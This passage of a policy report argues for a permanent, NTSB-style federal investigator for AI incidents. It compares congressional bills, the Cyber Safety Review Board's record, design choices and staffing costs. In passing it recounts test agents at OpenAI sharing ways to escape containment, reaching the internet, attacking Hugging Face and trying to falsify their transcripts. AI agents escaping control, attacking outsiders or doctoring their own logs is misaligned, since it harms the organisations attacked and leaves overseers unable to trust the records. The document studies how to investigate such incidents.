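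Staff must also be protected from their own employer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. That alone doesn't prove retaliation, but other staff may conclude that speaking up could get them fired, and a waiver from a regulator would not prevent that. California's SB 53 already forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Employees who speak to an incident investigator should have the same protection, however small the harm.

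Anyone who destroys or falsifies records, or lies to the inquiry, should lose all of this protection. That exception is fairly easy to apply, because investigators can check a statement against the logs. An exception for recklessness is harder to apply. Hawley has already called OpenAI's decision to continue testing reckless, and if the exception covers every decision that looks bad afterwards, nobody will believe the promise of protection. It should apply only where someone knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. A judge should decide that, because otherwise the investigators would be assigning blame again. The leaders who approved the restart on 7 July would then keep their protection unless they had known that the agents were sharing ways out. The judge would have to determine what they knew from that week's messages and incident files, which the compromise leaves open to the court.

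## Creating a permanent investigator for AI incidents

No inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is known to have had both legal powers and good access to the evidence. A permanent investigator could have both and still concentrate on causes. It would also be ready before the next incident, with staff who already knew how the developers work. Researchers have proposed several such bodies, but none of the main bills in Congress appears to create one.

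### What researchers have proposed

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian in September 2026 for a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at Hugging Face and how OpenAI behaved.

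They also propose limits to protect developers. An inquiry would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations of the same facts. Congress would have to word the limit on scope carefully. If "the incident" meant only the July attack, OpenAI could argue that the messages its staff noticed in May were outside the inquiry's scope.

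CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed an independent investigation agency in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents as part of a wider reporting system. Companies would have to report some incidents, anyone could report others voluntarily, and journalists and the public would have a separate channel. CSET favours this combination partly because voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Having several sources of reports would also make the investigator less dependent on developers to learn of incidents.

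GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which a government board or a private firm could conduct. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. An investigator needs this information first, because it can't demand records from an unidentified developer. Hugging Face published its disclosure four days before OpenAI's staff made the connection.

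*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the most forceful version of this proposal. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a safety case arguing that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause, and then require every relevant developer to change its procedures.

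Ortega defends each step by comparing it with nuclear power, aviation or research on dangerous organisms. But in aviation the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules, whereas Ortega's agency would do both. Combining the roles would save time after a first incident, but after a second the agency might have to judge whether its own orders had been adequate. The scheme also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed most of the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an internal model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use.

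### What the bills in Congress would create

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act as the bills that would regulate frontier AI most extensively. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but the comparison mentions no separate investigator in any of them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check a developer's safety work. The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports and give the government emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

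Representative Moran's reporting bill comes closer to an inquiry. The Commerce Secretary could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation for each day it continued, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. If a developer created material only to prepare a report, the bill would also stop anyone from using that material in a case against the developer. This resembles the protection for witness statements in a safety inquiry, but the official receiving the report could still punish the developer on other evidence.

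Senator Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, made up of outside experts and members chosen by several security and economic agencies. Its listed duties are to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write best practices, not to investigate incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest body, a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Policing is a different task from investigating, and a department whose head sits in the Cabinet would not be independent of the president.

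Members of Congress have proposed new investigative boards in other fields. AIP's *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in March, that would create a board to investigate certain major disasters. An AI equivalent would be harder to pass than to draft. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

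### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which investigated computer security incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2022 with a mix of officials and private experts, who served part-time alongside their regular jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas.

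The board's best-known inquiries, according to Gizmodo, covered Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software; the hacking group Lapsus$; and the 2023 break-in to mailboxes hosted by Microsoft. A board that depends on a department for its agenda can fail to review even the incident that led to its creation. Biden's order had told this board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it reviewed Log4Shell instead and never produced a SolarWinds report.

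The board's April 2024 report on Microsoft showed how much it could do when a company cooperated. Chinese hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm who was logging in, and used it to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. In September 2023, Microsoft had written that the hackers probably took the key from a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It later found no evidence of this but corrected its post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

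On 20 January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The CSRB was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had entered nine American telecommunications companies. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the dismissals could set back efforts to learn from the attack. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin predicted that replacement members would tell the department what it wanted to hear. Because the order covered every committee, it does not show that anyone meant to punish the board for its findings. But whatever the motive, an investigative board has little independence if one official can dismiss all its members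 with a memo.

Congress could have fixed some of these weaknesses with a statute that gave the board subpoena power, required it to investigate certain kinds of attack, and allowed only another law to abolish it. The Biden administration asked Congress in 2023 to write the board into law, but Congress did not. Even a statute might not have protected the members from dismissal. In the same week, the Trump administration disbanded a school safety board that Congress had established by law and that had first met only in October (Blad, 2025, *Trump Admin. Axes Newly Created School Safety Board*).

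Funding for permanent staff would probably have made more difference. The CSRB could have employed career investigators, who might have finished the factual work on Salt Typhoon after the board's members left. But Congress would have had to keep paying for them. Congress established the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, in 1990, but that board did not begin work until 1998.

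Fixed terms would have given the dismissed members a basis for a lawsuit in 2025, but they would offer much less protection now because of the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies. The investigator's work should therefore not depend entirely on its members. Congress could authorise career staff to open inquiries and publish factual reports without a board vote. A president who then dismissed the whole board would delay its conclusions, but staff could still publish the facts unless the president stopped them too.

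### Design choices

An agency that had to investigate every loss of control would soon have more cases than it could handle. According to California's complaint, there have been more than 80 at OpenAI alone. Congress could require an inquiry when an agent attacks an outside organisation or causes a death, and let the agency choose which other incidents and near misses to investigate. The agency should make that choice itself, because an official outside the agency who could block an inquiry could protect a company or another part of government.

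Ortega's trigger works before anyone suffers harm. If OpenAI had claimed in a safety case that agents under test could not reach the internet, the discovery of 26 May would have counted as an incident that day. A developer could avoid the trigger by making vaguer claims, so someone outside the company would have to check the wording.

The agency would need the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, enter offices, and order a company to preserve evidence as soon as it learns of an incident. It would also need to be able to run the models involved. Ortega suggests extensive access to a system's outputs and some access to its internals.

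Investigators can run their experiments on isolated machines at the developer's site and take away only the transcripts and results, so a thief who broke into the agency would not get the model's weights. The developer's staff should not be able to read the investigators' queries, because these would reveal what they suspect. Some evidence may also be classified. Under Warner's bill, members of the board would be sponsored for Top Secret clearances. These can take months to obtain, which is another reason to have permanent staff who already hold them.

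An investigator has to be independent of the regulator in its appointments and funding as well as its organisational structure. Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board depended on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for their seats, and a DHS agency that responds to cyberattacks supplied the board's support staff. An AI investigator inside the Commerce Department could face the same problem even if it were nominally separate.

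Hiring would be difficult. Most federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has let some financial regulators pay above the normal scale and could do the same here. The agency could also borrow specialists from industry, but there are so few frontier developers that almost every candidate would have worked for the company under investigation or for a competitor. Warner's bill would keep board members out of decisions that directly and materially benefit their employers. That is a sensible minimum, but it would not cover an investigator who hopes to join the company next year. A ban on taking such a job for a year after the case would help, but it would deter some good applicants.

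The CSRB's Microsoft review is a useful guide for setting deadlines, because it examined management as well as technology and took a little under eight months. An AI investigator could aim to warn other developers within days of finding a danger, publish the facts within two months and finish its investigation within nine. It would have to explain any delay publicly. The investigator should make the final decision on what to publish, after hearing the company's case for redactions. Details that would help an attacker could go in a confidential annex for other developers whose systems have the same weakness.

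The proposals differ most on what should happen to recommendations. Ortega's agency could order changes, while GovAI wants developers to make plans to fix failures and someone to check that they carry out those plans. The CSRB could do neither. Microsoft's president nevertheless told Congress in June 2024 that the company took responsibility for every issue in the board's report. But Microsoft had large government contracts to protect, and the report was widely publicized. Developers should have to respond publicly to every recommendation within, say, 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, which would keep some pressure on them even in cases that get little publicity. If a danger could not wait 90 days, the investigator could pass its evidence to a regulator with emergency powers.

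### How well the aviation model fits

The NTSB investigates many accidents that involve similar aircraft and similar mistakes. A new AI investigator would have far fewer and more varied cases, so it would find it hard to show, for example, that one kind of alert was misread more often than another. However, many copies of the same model run at once, so a flaw found in a single case may be present wherever people use that model. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI also shared an important feature, since they all began during tests.

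Models change much faster than aircraft. An airliner can stay in service for 30 years, so a finding about its design remains useful even if the report takes two years. A finding about one model's tendency to cheat may be out of date within months. Findings about the organisation last longer. The Tempe report's lesson about leaving a lone test driver unsupervised still applied after Uber had changed its software. An AI inquiry should share its technical findings with other developers early and spend the remaining time on how people made decisions.

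Aviation accidents are usually unintentional, whereas criminals and foreign governments deliberately misuse AI. The NTSB can let the FBI lead on an intentional crime, but that division would work less well for an AI attack that exploited a weakness in a developer's safeguards, because the crime and the safety failure would be the same event. The CSRB's record is reassuring because the board studied hackers' methods and their victims' defences without having to catch anyone. Publishing findings is still riskier than in aviation, since a report on how an attacker got past a safeguard can help another attacker.

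Secrecy is also a greater obstacle in AI than in aviation. Boeing has trade secrets, but its airline customers own the aircraft and employ engineers who know them well. Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable knowledge of its internal research model. The investigator would therefore depend heavily on the company's staff to explain the evidence, a weakness that RAND also found in the NTSB's party system.

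An investigator that dealt with the same few developers every year, and hired from them, could become too close to them. But the small number of developers also makes follow-up easier. An agency could visit every frontier developer in a few weeks to check whether each had adopted a recommendation, which the NTSB could not do with every aircraft operator in the country.

AI investigators would have a great advantage over aviation investigators because they can repeat the event. With a saved model, they can run something close to the original incident hundreds of times, changing one instruction to see how it affects the outcome. They may not be able to recreate everything, especially if the incident involved outside websites that have since changed.

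An agent's transcripts would also give investigators far more detailed evidence than a flight recorder provides. The OpenAI agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts seriously complicate this, but METR and Redwood still reconstructed most of a complex attack from those transcripts.

The aviation model is therefore a better guide to the investigator's powers and independence than to its methods. An AI investigator would need to work faster than the NTSB, run more experiments and learn more from near misses.

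### What ten major inquiries a year would take

The METR and Redwood inquiry took three investigators four weeks, or roughly three person-months, and did not cover managers' decisions. An inquiry that covered those decisions, reran the models and wrote recommendations would take much more work. If it needed eight people for the first three months and four for the next six, it would take 48 person-months. Ten such inquiries a year would take 480 person-months. If leave and training left each investigator ten months a year for cases, the agency would need 48 investigators.

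| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Case teams: technical investigators, interviewers, specialists in how organisations fail | 48 |
| Secure computing: storing evidence and rerunning models | 8 |
| Sorting incoming reports and making short inquiries into near misses | 8 |
| Subpoenas, redactions, publication and follow-up of recommendations | 8 |
| Management, administration and security | 8 |
| Total | 80 |

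The NTSB spends about $350,000 per employee, including travel, offices and other costs. At that rate, 80 staff would cost $28 million a year. Hiring AI specialists for half the case investigator jobs and all the computing jobs, at an extra $200,000 each, would add $6.4 million. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, so $1 million seems a reasonable allowance for a fuller inquiry, or $10 million for ten. The total would be about $44 million a year.

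These assumptions could easily be wrong. If each inquiry took twice as much work and computing, the agency would need 128 staff and about $76 million. That is still less than Congress has considered spending on testing. A 2026 draft bill would have given CAISI $300 million over three years to evaluate frontier models, according to Gizmodo.

On average, 2.5 inquiries would be in their busy first three months at any time. If incidents occurred at random, four or more inquiries would be at that stage about 24% of the time, and the agency would be short of people. Incidents would probably cluster more than this, because developers run similar tests on similar models and one company's disclosure prompts others to search their logs. The agency should therefore sign contracts with outside experts in advance, so that it can call on them within a day or two.

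### The alternatives

A regulator could start sooner, since the main bills would create one anyway, and it could order a repair as soon as it found a fault. But the MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer released an advanced model. If an approved model then caused an incident, the regulator would have to investigate whether its own approval was a mistake. The SAFE AI Act raises a similar problem, because its government evaluators would already be working inside the company and might have missed the warnings. Engineers would also have good reason to be guarded with an official who could fine their employer. A regulator should still investigate possible breaches of its rules, but it should not be the only body that examines the causes of an incident.

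A temporary commission can have more prestige than a small agency, and can examine the government's own failures. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes one with members from Congress, industry and elsewhere, which would have six months to produce its first report. It would be well suited to its job of advising on what government should do about AI, but investigating incidents requires people who can start the same week. The 9/11 Commission, one of Baird's precedents, was created by a law of November 2002, more than a year after the attacks. In that time, an AI developer could have deleted its test logs. A commission also closes when it finishes its report, so it can't check whether anyone followed its advice.

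Accredited private investigators could probably recruit specialists more easily than a federal agency. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so an industry of such auditors may soon exist anyway. Under an earlier draft bill, CAISI would have licensed verification organisations to look for critical safety incidents. The bill would also have fined developers $1 million per violation for failing to report hazards these organisations found. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

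The more serious worry is that a firm that depends on developers for income will be too lenient with them. It might also have to investigate an incident at a company whose safeguards it had recently approved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private firms are needed at all for safety assessments. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The same reasoning applies to investigations, which would be even less frequent than assessments.

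Private firms would be more useful if they worked for a public investigator. The agency would choose the firm, pay it from a charge on all frontier developers, use its own subpoenas to obtain the evidence and decide what to publish. Arnold and Llerena's proposal allows for outside experts. Using private firms would let the agency take its first cases while it was still hiring. Congress would still have to pass a law giving the agency subpoena power, because without it the firm would again have to negotiate with the developer over which questions it could ask.
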